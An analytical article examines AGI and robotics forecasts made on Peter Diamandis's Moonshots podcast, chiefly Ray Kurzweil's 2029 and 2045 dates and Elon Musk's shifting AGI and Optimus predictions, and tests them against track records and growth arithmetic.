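# AGI forecasts on Peter Diamandis's Moonshots podcast

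## The podcast and Ray Kurzweil's forecast of AGI by 2029

*Moonshots* is a podcast about technology and its effects on society. Its host, Peter Diamandis, founded XPRIZE, an organization that runs prize competitions for inventors, and co-founded Singularity University, a California school for executives and entrepreneurs. Much of the show concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Hosts and guests give dates for its arrival and for the developments they expect to follow. As of December 2026, some of those dates have passed.

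The oldest forecast still under discussion is from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading text aloud and later joined Google. In 1999 he predicted that machines would reach human level by 2029, and he has kept to that date ever since.

Most episodes are conversations about the week's AI news between Diamandis and three regulars. Salim Ismail founded OpenExO, a company that advises firms on fast growth. Dave Blundin runs the venture capital firm Link Ventures. Alexander Wissner-Gross is a computer scientist with his own company, Reified. Emad Mostaque, founder of Intelligent Internet, often joins them. The episode list for PHD Ventures' *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* shows about two episodes a week in spring 2026, ranging from under half an hour to over two and a half hours. The list also includes interviews with people such as Elon Musk and the former Google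 chief Eric Schmidt.

Nearly everyone on the podcast earns money from businesses tied to the future they describe. Diamandis and Blundin promote a venture fund on air, and Ismail is a partner in the Organizational Singularity Fund. Diamandis interrupts episodes to advertise his newsletter, which he says lets readers see ten years ahead of everybody else, and he records some episodes at his own Abundance360 summit. He has also read advertisements for Fountain Life, a longevity company he co-founded. People who sell early notice of upheaval do better if the upheaval is close, though that doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

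Kurzweil is an old ally of Diamandis as well as a guest, so Diamandis is unlikely to question him aggressively. They founded Singularity University together, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that it initially charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training and $25,000 for a ten-week course. Diamandis also introduced Kurzweil to Google's co-founder Larry Page, who bought Kurzweil's company. On the cover of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, Diamandis calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age".

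### What the words mean on the show

In *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), episode 221 of Moonshots, Diamandis asked what AGI is and how anyone would know it had arrived, and the panel disagreed. Wissner-Gross said general intelligence arrived long ago, and compared the term to a Rorschach test in which everyone sees their own definition. Ismail expected something that complements human intelligence, and borrowed investor Reid Hoffman's image of a single mind with the skills of the world's best artist, marine biologist and accountant, which could find things where those fields overlap. Blundin, who works with AI agents seven or eight hours a day, thought people who debate the definition were missing out.

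A year earlier, in *Moonshots EP 153*, Diamandis (2025) hosted Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google X, who argued that AGI was effectively here already. His evidence was the score of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and he considered further quibbling over definitions irrelevant.

Kurzweil's definition of AGI is much more demanding. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he says that AGI will do "what an expert in every field can do all at the same time". In episode 223 of *Moonshots*, in January 2026, he added that it must combine insights across thousands of fields. He gave a looser definition on the radio program Science Friday, where he described AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do, which a machine of ordinary skill might satisfy.

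On the show, "superintelligence" means AI far beyond the best humans, though Musk reserves the word for AI that exceeds all human intelligence combined. "Singularity" is used even more loosely. Kurzweil uses it for the point, around 2045, when people who have merged with AI become a thousand times more intelligent. Diamandis opened 2026 by calling it the "year of the singularity". A few minutes into the episode, Wissner-Gross replied that every point on an exponential curve feels like the most important one.

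Ismail had raised the underlying difficulty two years before, in February 2024. In episode 84 of Moonshots, *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech*, he complained that nobody has defined intelligence or explained what it would mean for AI to overtake human intelligence. By his count, IQ tests measure only about two of the twelve or so facets of intelligence. In the same episode, the hosts discussed a chart of how quickly forecasters were pulling their AGI dates forward, even though Ismail had just called the event undefined. Ismail was not entirely consistent either, since he also declared that the singularity in AI had already happened, meaning that change now outpaces people's ability to process it.

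His objection matters because grading a forecast requires a resolution criterion, an observable fact fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true. "AGI by 2029" has no such criterion until somebody names the tests, the pass mark and the judges. Gawdat in 2025 and Wissner-Gross in 2026 said AGI had arrived, while Kurzweil said in both years that it had not. They were looking at much the same AI systems, and no experiment could have settled the dispute because they disagreed about what "AGI" means. A forecaster who leaves the term undefined can also claim success at almost any time, or postpone failure.

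One part of Kurzweil's forecast does have a criterion that a judge could score in 2029. More than twenty years ago he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a machine would pass a version of the Turing test, in which human judges question people and a computer and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil now thinks passing this test is easier and less significant than reaching AGI, because it only requires a machine to resemble an ordinary person.

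### Why 2029, and why not the singularity until 2045

In episode 223 Kurzweil repeated his 2029 date and contrasted it with Musk's forecast of 2026. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as expecting many things in 2026 "that remind us of AGI" without convincing people. He said people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, and added, "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it." A year earlier he had described the same pattern to TWiT, saying that some people would claim machines had passed the Turing test, and that after about five years nobody would dispute it. His forecast is partly about opinion, and "everyone" is a demanding standard because a single dissenting expert would be enough to make it false.

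Kurzweil returned for episode 261, published on June 3, 2026, with Steven Kotler, an occasional co-author of Diamandis's. PHD Ventures titled the episode *Why AGI Is Close but Not Here Yet*. By the definition Kurzweil had given in January, AI still lacked breadth, because no single system had expert skill in every field and could combine its knowledge. In the TWiT interview, he had said that AI also lacked a consistent personality.

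In episode 223, in an exchange that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, one of the hosts suggested to Kurzweil that sixteen more years is a long wait for the singularity if machines reach human level in 2029 and keep improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that 2045 is when "our" intelligence will be a thousand times greater, and that he does not picture AI as a separate thing that people consult. In his view, AGI concerns only machines, while the singularity also requires people to connect their brains to them so closely that they can no longer tell which of their ideas are biological, and this is why it takes until 2045. He expects high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces in the mid-2030s, and told TWiT that they will not need surgery. He also rejects the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself to superhuman levels within months, and expects fast but continuous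 growth. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain–computer interface company, so he has a professional stake in this part of his forecast.

A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten doublings in the sixteen years from 2029 to 2045 means one every 1.6 years.

His other statements do not fit that pace. In episode 223 he also said that "the next 10 years" would bring the thousandfold gain, which puts the singularity around 2036 and requires a doubling every year from January 2026. If the doublings start only with AGI in 2029, reaching ten by 2036 requires one about every eight months. He told TWiT that the singularity would make people a million times smarter by 2045, which requires twenty doublings in the sixteen years after 2029, or one about every ten months. He has kept the 2045 date for two decades,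 but the gain he predicts for that year has varied by a factor of a thousand.

### The argument from cheaper computing

Kurzweil gets his dates from a chart that he usually asks interviewers to put on the screen. It plots how many calculations per second one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, using a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

1. The price of computing has fallen exponentially since 1939.
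2. The fall has survived several changes of technology, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. It is therefore broader than Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, and should survive the next change too.
3. Software improves at the same time, so that the cost of getting a given result falls faster than the cost of the hardware.
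4. Abilities that were once unaffordable become possible when computing is cheap enough. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are his main example.
5. If the trend continues, machines will match human experts in every field by 2029.

The chart begins with the Z2, a relay computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in 1939, at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. It ends with a recent Nvidia chip at half a trillion. Kurzweil calls this a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. The TWiT transcript is automatic, but TWiT's edited article *Beyond AGI* gives the same figure. Dividing half a trillion by 0.000007 gives about 71 quadrillion, which matches his number within rounding. The increase amounts to 56 doublings over the 85 or so years to the middle of the 2020s, or one every 1.5 years.

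This is very nearly the pace his singularity requires. In effect, the 2045 forecast assumes that the intelligence of merged humans will grow about as fast as computing per dollar has grown since the Second World War. The chart provides no evidence for this strong assumption because it includes only machines.

The curve fits the evidence fairly well for most of its length. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2001) found that computing performance per dollar grew by about 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 1.6 years. He also found that progress was slow in the century before World War II, perhaps tenfold in all, so the exponential growth had a beginning and is not a law of nature. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an updated version of Kurzweil's chart, shows computing per dollar doubling every two years over the whole period and every year over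 the latest 35 years.

Recent decades are more contested. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends Kurzweil's faster curve against several analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. The choice of doubling time matters a good deal for his second date. The following table shows when ten more doublings would be complete under different doubling times, starting from human-level AI in 2029.

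| Estimate of computing per dollar | Doubling time | Thousandfold gain complete |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's chart, 1939 to mid-2020s | 1.5 years | 2044 |
| Nordhaus, 1940–2001 | 1.6 years | 2045 |
| *Moore's Law over 125 years*, latest 35 years | 1 year | 2039 |
| *Moore's Law over 125 years*, whole period | 2 years | 2049 |
| Slower recent estimates | 2–3 years | 2049–2059 |

Trends of this kind can also stop. In episode 221, Diamandis gave the example of passenger travel, whose speed rose until Concorde and has since fallen. Wissner-Gross recalled that about twenty years ago he asked Kurzweil what it meant when historical events did not fit his accelerating trend line, and did not get a good answer.

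Even if the trend line holds, the step from there to AGI is the weakest in the argument. A price curve shows how fast computing gets cheaper, but not how much of it general intelligence needs or whether anybody will know how to use it. The roboticist Hans Moravec also reasoned from exponential growth in computing, and in 1988 he was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, a forecast now listed in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). He and Kurzweil were both careful and extrapolated from the same growth, but their forecasts are nineteen years apart because they made different assumptions about the brain and software. Small changes in those assumptions move the date a long way. At a doubling every 1.5 years, a tenfold error in the estimate of how much computing a mind requires shifts the date by five years.

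Kurzweil's earlier forecast for computer hardware was too optimistic. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing roughly $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compared this with an Apple desktop computer and found the computer about a thousand times too slow. That comparison is harsh, because specialized AI chips do far more calculations per dollar. But Kurzweil's own chart also shows a shortfall. It gives half a trillion calculations per second per dollar in the mid-2020s, so $6,000 bought 3 million billion per second, less than a sixth of his forecast for 2019. If the chart's trend continues, $6,000 will buy the forecast speed in about 2028.

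But language models were writing good code and passing for human in conversation before a cheap computer had the power of a brain by Kurzweil's measure. They run in data centers that cost billions, and their makers spent far more on each new model than on the one before. A chart of computing *per dollar* doesn't show that increase in spending. If AGI arrives by 2029, it will have come about somewhat differently than he projected.

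Kurzweil can reasonably answer the charge that computing is not enough by pointing out that he never said it was. He told TWiT that it is "a necessary capability" and that software can contribute gains of millions to one. Counting both hardware and software, he put the total improvement since 1939 at something like a million quadrillion, or one doubling every 1.2 years. He can also point out that researchers had wanted machines that handle language since the 1950s, got them when computing became cheap enough to train very large networks, and have made quick gains since. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished a 2005 review that identifies Moore's Law as the key to Kurzweil's case, and added the quip that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. He published this in October 2026, five months after the *Moonshots* panel discussed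 an OpenAI model's disproof of an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Twenty years looks like a less plausible guess than Kurzweil's 2029.

If software can add anything from nothing to a factor of millions, depending on the task, the hardware trend cannot single out 2029 over 2025 or 2035. It supports the weaker claim that someone writing in 1999 should have expected human-level AI within a few decades. That claim was worth making at the time. Kurzweil recalls that when Stanford gathered several hundred experts to examine his prediction, the consensus was that it would take a hundred years.

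### Who says 86 percent of his predictions came true

Summaries of episode 223 repeat the often-cited claim that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions have been correct. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* presents the figure as a thirty-year track record. *Futurist predictions*, a critical review of several forecasters, quotes an article in which Diamandis calls the rate "stunning".

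In October 2010, Kurzweil graded his own record in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* lists his marks as 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86 percent. "Essentially correct" covers predictions that came true a year or two late. The 86 percent figure comes from one set of ten-year forecasts in one book, so it doesn't measure his accuracy over thirty years of forecasting.

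Even the number of predictions depends on who counts them and when. IEEE Spectrum reports an earlier self-assessment of the same book in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in total. Forecasters may simply grade themselves generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist graded his own forecasts from the 1990s and rated 88 percent correct or essentially correct.

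Other people have graded the predictions much lower than Kurzweil did. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers from the forum LessWrong judged the 2009 predictions and found 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group of graders was stricter, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Graders who misunderstand a prediction are more likely to mark it false than true, which counts against Kurzweil, and grades for vague predictions depend on how charitable the grader is. Still, misreading probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded that the forecasts were surprisingly good for their kind, but that Kurzweil's assessment of them was very inaccurate. That seems fair, as getting around four in ten specific claims right ten years ahead is respectable.

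Kurzweil did worse at predicting twenty years ahead. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgments on 105 predictions from the same book. They judged more than half the predictions strongly wrong. The AGI forecast also comes from that book and looked thirty years ahead, though Kurzweil could have revised it since and was still defending it three years before the 2029 date.

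The average may also be misleading, because his misses are not spread evenly. One volunteer who had graded the earlier predictions thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did considerably better on software. That is mildly encouraging for his 2029 forecast, which is mostly about software, and discouraging for his 2045 forecast, which depends on putting machines into people's heads. His record on human biology is poor. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that technology would return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. In 2024 he told an audience at South by Southwest that by 2029 medical progress would give diligent people back a year of life expectancy for each year they lived. In episode 223, the date given for this was 2032.

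## When Musk and the hosts said AGI would arrive

Kurzweil has kept the same date since 1999. Between March 2024 and July 2026, Musk gave several dates for two different milestones. He generally uses "AGI" for AI that is better than any individual person, and he expects AI to exceed all humans combined a few years later.

### Musk's dates

Diamandis interviewed Musk by video link on March 19, 2024, and released the conversation as episode 91. RDCO's *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, a machine-made summary from the firm Ray Data Co, gives the end of 2025 as his "50th percentile" for the first milestone, meaning he thought there was an even chance it would happen by then. It gives 2029–2030 for the second. The exact wording is uncertain. Observer (2024) reported the same talk as a forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, which combines the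 two milestones.

But Musk said much the same three weeks later to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024), he defines AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expects it "probably next year, within two years". According to Newser's *Elon Musk Offers a Chilling Prediction on AI's Smarts*, he also told Tangen that AI would outdo all humans combined within five years if there was enough electricity and hardware. Newser adds that he had earlier guessed 2029 for full AGI, the same year as Kurzweil's prediction.

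Diamandis asked Musk again in October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh. New Atlas quotes Musk as saying that AI would do anything any human can do "possibly within the next year or two", and would match all humans combined perhaps three years after that. Fortune (2024) pointed out that he was raising billions of dollars for his AI company, xAI, at the time. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon help companies like xAI raise money.

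Diamandis and Blundin recorded episode 220 with Musk on December 22, 2025, and released it in January. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Musk says, "I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026," and adds that he has been saying so for a while. He was also "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported both forecasts.

By July 2026 he sounded less sure of the second date. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, he said AI "may" exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, and called this a guess. In Cockatoo's fuller transcript, he expects AI to be "far greater" than that sum within ten years.

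| When he said it | Better than any one human | Beyond all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast | 2029 | – |
| March 2024 | End of 2025, at even odds | 2029 or 2030 |
| April 2024 | End of 2025, or within two years | By about 2029 |
| October 2024 | Late 2025 to late 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| December 2025 | 2026 | By 2030 |
| July 2026 | – | About 2031 |

### What a moving date shows about a forecaster

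Between March 2024 and December 2025, a span of 21 months, Musk's AGI date moved about 12 months later. A sensible forecaster's date should move later when the event fails to happen. Suppose that in March 2024 someone gives even odds that AGI will arrive within 21 months, thinks it equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't already, and learns nothing else in the meantime. If AGI hasn't arrived after 21 months, their new median is another 21 months away, in September 2027. Musk moved his date by little more than half as much. That makes sense if he thought the chance of AGI was rising each month, and AI did improve a great deal over that period.

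A single missed median is also weak evidence of poor forecasting, because half of all events should fall after a good forecaster's median date. Musk first moved his date earlier, from 2029 to 2025, and his later forecast of 2026 was still three years earlier than his original one.

His forecasts for the second milestone are more suspect. In April 2024 he put it within five years, and in July 2026 he put it roughly five years away. The predicted date held fairly steady for most of that time, then slipped by about a year in the seven months after he said he was confident. He may say "five years" when he means "soon but not yet". Someone who always predicts that an event is five years away can keep doing so indefinitely without being proved wrong.

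Musk's shorter forecasts with clear outcomes are a better guide to his judgment. In March 2026, he admitted in episode 239 (transcribed in Moonshots' *Elon Musk*, 2026) that xAI's model Grok was behind its competitors on coding, but he thought it would catch up and pass them by about the middle of the year. In July he told The Economist that Anthropic was the leader in AI. RDCO notes that he has forecast fully self-driving Teslas for "next year" since 2016. These misses all concern his own companies, where a date is partly a target for the staff, so his forecasts about AI as a whole may be less wrong. Still, all of these forecasts were too early, and a reader who added a year or two to any of his dates would have done better than one who took it literally.

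### Whether self-improvement would bring the second date forward

Musk bases his forecasts on growth rates. In March 2024 he said the computing power devoted to AI was growing tenfold every six months. By October he was saying that AI itself was getting ten times better each year, though he conceded that this is hard to quantify. In episode 220 he expected the tenfold annual improvement to continue for the foreseeable future, because algorithms and chips were improving while budgets grew.

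The forecast is hard to check because "ten times better" has no unit. One possible unit is the human mind. If AGI starts as the equivalent of one human mind and the total grows tenfold a year, matching eight billion people takes almost ten years, until about 2036. To get there in three or four years, the world's data centers would have to be running between 800,000 and 8 million human-level minds on the day AGI arrived. That may be possible, since companies can run many copies of a model at once, but his 2030 date then depends on how many copies the available chips can run, and he didn't give that number.

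Blundin thought 2030 was "way pessimistic". He argued that if AGI arrived in 2026, AI would soon be improving its own algorithms, and gains of a thousandfold or ten thousandfold would follow very quickly. At Musk's rate of tenfold a year, gains of that size would take three or four years, until about 2030. The two men disagreed about whether AI that improves itself would speed up the rate of progress, and by how much.

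Musk made two points in the same interview that give reason to doubt Blundin's forecast, though he wasn't responding to Blundin. He said that better algorithms could make AI about a hundred times more intelligent for its file size, and that almost nobody in the field appreciated this. Even this bullish estimate is ten to a hundred times smaller than the gain Blundin expected from algorithms alone. Musk also said that electricity and cooling would limit AI for at least two more years. That limit would apply to automated AI research too, because AI researchers need powered chips to run their experiments, however quickly they think of them.

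Any research that AI still can't do would also slow progress, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows by how much. If AI did half of all research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast. For research to go a thousand times as fast, AI would have to do 99.9 percent of it.

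Blundin could reply that he was talking about what happens *after* AGI, when by definition AI would do all of the research. This is fair if AGI means AI that can do anything a human can do. His argument doesn't work for the looser kind of AGI that several people on the show think already exists, because people would still do the slowest parts of the research. Under the stricter definition, the gap between the two milestones could well be shorter than Musk's four years, but then AGI itself was unlikely to come in 2026.

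In episode 239, Musk said that each model already helps build the next, with people gradually dropping out of the process, and that self-improvement might be fully automated by the end of 2026, "but not later than next year". (The machine-made summary above the transcript wrongly gives the year as 2024.) Diamandis asked whether this would lead to a "hard takeoff", the kind of sudden leap that Kurzweil rules out, and Musk answered that it had already begun. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after the later of Musk's two dates.

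In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord also objects that even if self-improvement produced an extraordinarily intelligent system inside a data center, it might lack the abilities needed to transform the economy straight away. Blundin's argument, if it works, therefore supports an early date for superintelligence but doesn't establish when it would affect the wider economy.

### The hosts' own positions

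The regular panelists mostly gave earlier dates than Musk. In October 2025, according to RDCO's *Moonshots EP 201* (2025), all four hosts agreed that they were already living inside the singularity. Wissner-Gross compared it to a curve that looks vertical to an observer in 1900 but smooth to anyone on it. But if the singularity feels ordinary from the inside, no experience could be evidence against being in one. Ismail joked that he had resisted the idea but had now entered Wissner-Gross's "reality distortion field".

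Ismail objected again within days. RDCO's *moonshots ep202 nvidia chip robotics agi 2026 transcript* (2025) doesn't label its speakers, but the context usually makes clear who is talking. Diamandis read out a forecast by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry, who said that the scientific breakthroughs needed for AGI had already happened and that people might declare AGI by the end of 2026. He mentioned that Wissner-Gross dated AGI to at least five years earlier, around 2020. Ismail then said that he hated the whole conversation because he had counted fourteen definitions and no test. Diamandis closed the subject with "I'm going to declare AGI is here", and somebody added, "whatever that is".

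In the same discussion, Mostaque compared Madry's date with that of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought AGI was ten years away. Mostaque said the median of the two was 2029, as Kurzweil had predicted. The midpoint of 2026 and 2035 is the middle of 2030. Madry and Karpathy also defined AGI differently, and two forecasts are too few to make a useful survey.

Six weeks later the panel released episode 212. Moonshots' *Our Updated AGI Timeline, 57% Job Automation Risk* (2025) lists Naveen Jain, founder of the health company Viome, alongside Ismail and Wissner-Gross. RDCO's *Moonshots EP 212* (2025) records no new AGI date from any of them. It describes a discussion of Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who argued that simply making models larger would not lead to superintelligence and that AI had returned to an "age of research". Sutskever defines AGI by an extraordinary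 ability to keep learning. Wissner-Gross, usually the most bullish of the regulars, agreed with part of Sutskever's argument and noted that the size of the leading models was leveling off.

Diamandis was also careless about who agreed with Musk. In episode 221, in January 2026, he said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Eric Schmidt had told the show much the same as Musk about AGI in 2026. Immediately afterward, he recalled sharing a stage with Schmidt and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had both put it five or six years away. The episode also included a clip of Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who said that AI had passed human ability by some definitions but still couldn't do many things people can. She thought the concept of AGI might be outdated. Wissner-Gross proposed using benchmarks instead of arguing about the word.

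Diamandis was still saying "We're in the singularity" in July 2026. He was more anxious in his November 30 newsletter, *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026), where he wrote that the next 18 months, to the end of May 2028, would probably define the century. He reported that even the historian Yuval Noah Harari now finds Kurzweil's 2029 forecast "so conservative". He also called for AI companies to pace their progress deliberately, with common limits and safety tests of each model by rival laboratories. Less than a year earlier, in episode 220, Blundin had suggested that nobody could deliberately slow down, and Diamandis had agreed that it was impossible. His dates hardly changed over the year, but he became much less willing to treat the pace of AI progress as inevitable.

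### Whether AGI arrived in 2026

In early December 2026, the deadline in Musk's forecast was less than four weeks away. Whether the forecast came true depends on which of his definitions of AGI one uses.

In April 2024, Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human. By that definition, his forecast is arguably right in some fields. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture settled a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for eighty years. But "smartest" normally implies more than one subject, and nobody has shown that AI leads across all mental work.

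Musk's forecast looks wrong by the definition of AGI he gave in October 2024, which was AI that can do anything any human can do. In July 2026 Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reviewed trials in which AI managers ran a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concluded that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. He counts the gap between AI's performance on tidy work and on messy work among the four largest open questions in AGI forecasting.

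Whether AGI has arrived is hardest to judge under the looser definition in common use, AI that matches people across most mental work. Someone who counts tasks that fit in a chat window could reasonably say it has, while someone who counts whole jobs would say it hasn't. AI does not yet meet Kurzweil's standard of expert skill in every field at once. "AGI in 2026" was therefore wrong in the sense Musk's own words most naturally suggest, but it was a better forecast than most people would have thought when he made it.

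### How other forecasters compare

Forecasts from outside the show span more than a decade, partly because they describe different events.

| Forecaster | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Madry, October 2025 | People might declare AGI as AI spreads through the economy | End of 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher (a company target) | March 2028 |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | Expert skill in every field at once | 2029 |
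| Li and Schmidt, as Diamandis recalled in January 2026 | AGI, undefined | About 2031 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AI that can do everything a human can, as Mostaque understood it | About 2035 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world and at least double scientific progress | Median of 2038 |

Ord's date is the latest in the table, and his threshold is the highest. The date is the median of a very wide range, and he couldn't rule out AI reaching that threshold within nine months. Musk's 2026 and Ord's 2038 could in principle both be right, because a machine could be smarter than any individual for years before it could take over the world.

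Professional forecasters have changed their minds at least as often as Musk. According to Wiblin (2026), expected dates moved earlier in early 2025, after OpenAI released o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, they moved back to later than they had been before those models appeared. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* includes a December 2025 update to the model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and a news story headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

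The *Moonshots* panel said during that same half year that it was already living in the singularity, and Musk repeated his 2026 forecast at the end of the period. They ignored a shift in opinion that now looks mistaken, at least about mathematics. That doesn't prove they had seen something others missed, since the hosts had been announcing AGI in good and bad months for AI, though Musk had more to lose than they did by naming a year.

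## Forecasts of humanoid robots and job losses

The future Musk describes on *Moonshots* depends on humanoid robots as well as AI that can think. He expects these robots, general-purpose machines with a roughly human shape, to do the physical work. Tesla, which he runs, makes one called Optimus, so he is forecasting the success of his own product.

In episode 220, recorded in December 2025, Diamandis asked Musk when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best human surgeons. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk said three years, then allowed four to leave some margin. He expected there to be more Optimus robots that were great surgeons than there were surgeons on Earth, and he agreed with Diamandis that medical school was now "pointless". When Diamandis reminded him of his forecast in Saudi Arabia of 10 billion humanoids by 2040, Musk called it a "low number".

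Diamandis expected humanoids in homes by the end of 2026. Musk was vaguer about household robots. He didn't yet know whether Tesla would sell or lease them, though he thought that within two years robots in general would no longer be rare.

### Whether Optimus is on schedule

In episode 239, in March 2026, Musk said he expected Tesla to start making Optimus 3 that summer, very slowly at first, and to reach high volume around the summer of 2027, according to the transcript from Moonshots.

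The first date was about right. On October 21, Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont, California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company had installed most of a line capable of making a million robots a year, and that Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. The second date has slipped a little. In early December, Musk said that Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). This is a fairly good record for Musk, given that Tesla had missed ambitious Optimus production targets before, according to Fortune.

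Nobody outside Tesla knows how many robots its Optimus line has made. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that the company described the line only as an "Early Ramp". The robots also can't do much yet. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that Musk said Tesla must still fix several things, including the AI, the electromechanical design and the risk that a robot wears out after a month of use. Tesla expects to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs.

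That leaves about a year between the first outside deliveries and Musk's three-year deadline for surgery. The world has more than a million surgeons, so Tesla would need to run its Fremont line at full capacity for all of 2028 and turn nearly every robot into a great surgeon. His forecast looks very unlikely to come true on time, even with the extra year he allowed.

The arguments for this forecast in episode 220 were also weak. Diamandis said that robots would share their memories, so each one would have the experience of every operation that any of them had performed. But somebody has to let the robots perform those operations first, and Tesla lacks enough experience even for factory tasks. Lambert reports that it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice. Musk's own example was LASIK, in which a machine aims a laser at the patient's eye. LASIK is good evidence that surgery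 can be automated, but the machine does only one operation and has no hands, which suggests that a humanoid is the wrong tool.

### The "triple exponential"

Musk argues that humanoid robots will progress quickly because their usefulness is the product of AI software, AI chips and the body's dexterity, each of which grows exponentially. He calls this a "triple exponential".

The product of three exponentials is a single exponential with a shorter doubling time. If each factor doubles every two years, then after *t* years each has grown by a factor of 2^(t/2) and their product by a factor of 2^(3t/2), which doubles every eight months. Over four years, each factor quadruples and the product grows 64-fold. That would be very fast, but it is the same kind of growth that Kurzweil sees in computing.

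The bigger problem is that Musk multiplies the factors, which assumes that a large gain in one makes up for a small gain in another. If usefulness depends on the weakest part, the robot improves only as fast as that part does. Suppose software and chips each double in capability every year, but hands take five years to double. After five years, the robot would be about 2,000 times as useful under Musk's formula (32 × 32 × 2), but only twice as useful if its hands limit what it can do.

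Tesla's experience so far fits the second description better. In October one of its engineers named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware, and Musk agreed that it was the main issue. Robot fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Faster chips don't solve that problem. Musk reasoned similarly about AI in episode 220, when he told Blundin to pick a date and ask which single factor, such as chips or power, would limit AI on that date.

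Neither formula is quite right. Good software can compensate for a robot's clumsy hand when it carries boxes, but much less when it stitches an artery. Multiplying the three factors also counts some progress twice, because better chips are one reason AI software improves.

### What 10 billion robots by 2040 would require

Estimates of how many humanoids exist differ, but not by enough to matter here. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 shipped in 2025, up 508 percent from 2024 (CGTN, 2026), which implies about 3,000 in 2024. Another firm, Omdia, counted about 13,000 for 2025 (TechNode, 2026). On IDC's figures, makers had shipped roughly 21,000 by the end of 2025, ignoring the small numbers before 2024.

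To get from 21,000 to 10 billion by the end of 2040, the total would have to grow about 139 percent a year for fifteen years. By comparison, the total number of Falcon 9 launches by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, grew 38 percent a year for eight years. Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who started building humanoids at MIT in 1992, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the speed of this expansion surprised him, and he considers the growth rate very high for a complex technology.

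| Growth in total humanoids per year | Total by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| 38 percent (Falcon 9's rate) | 2.6 million |
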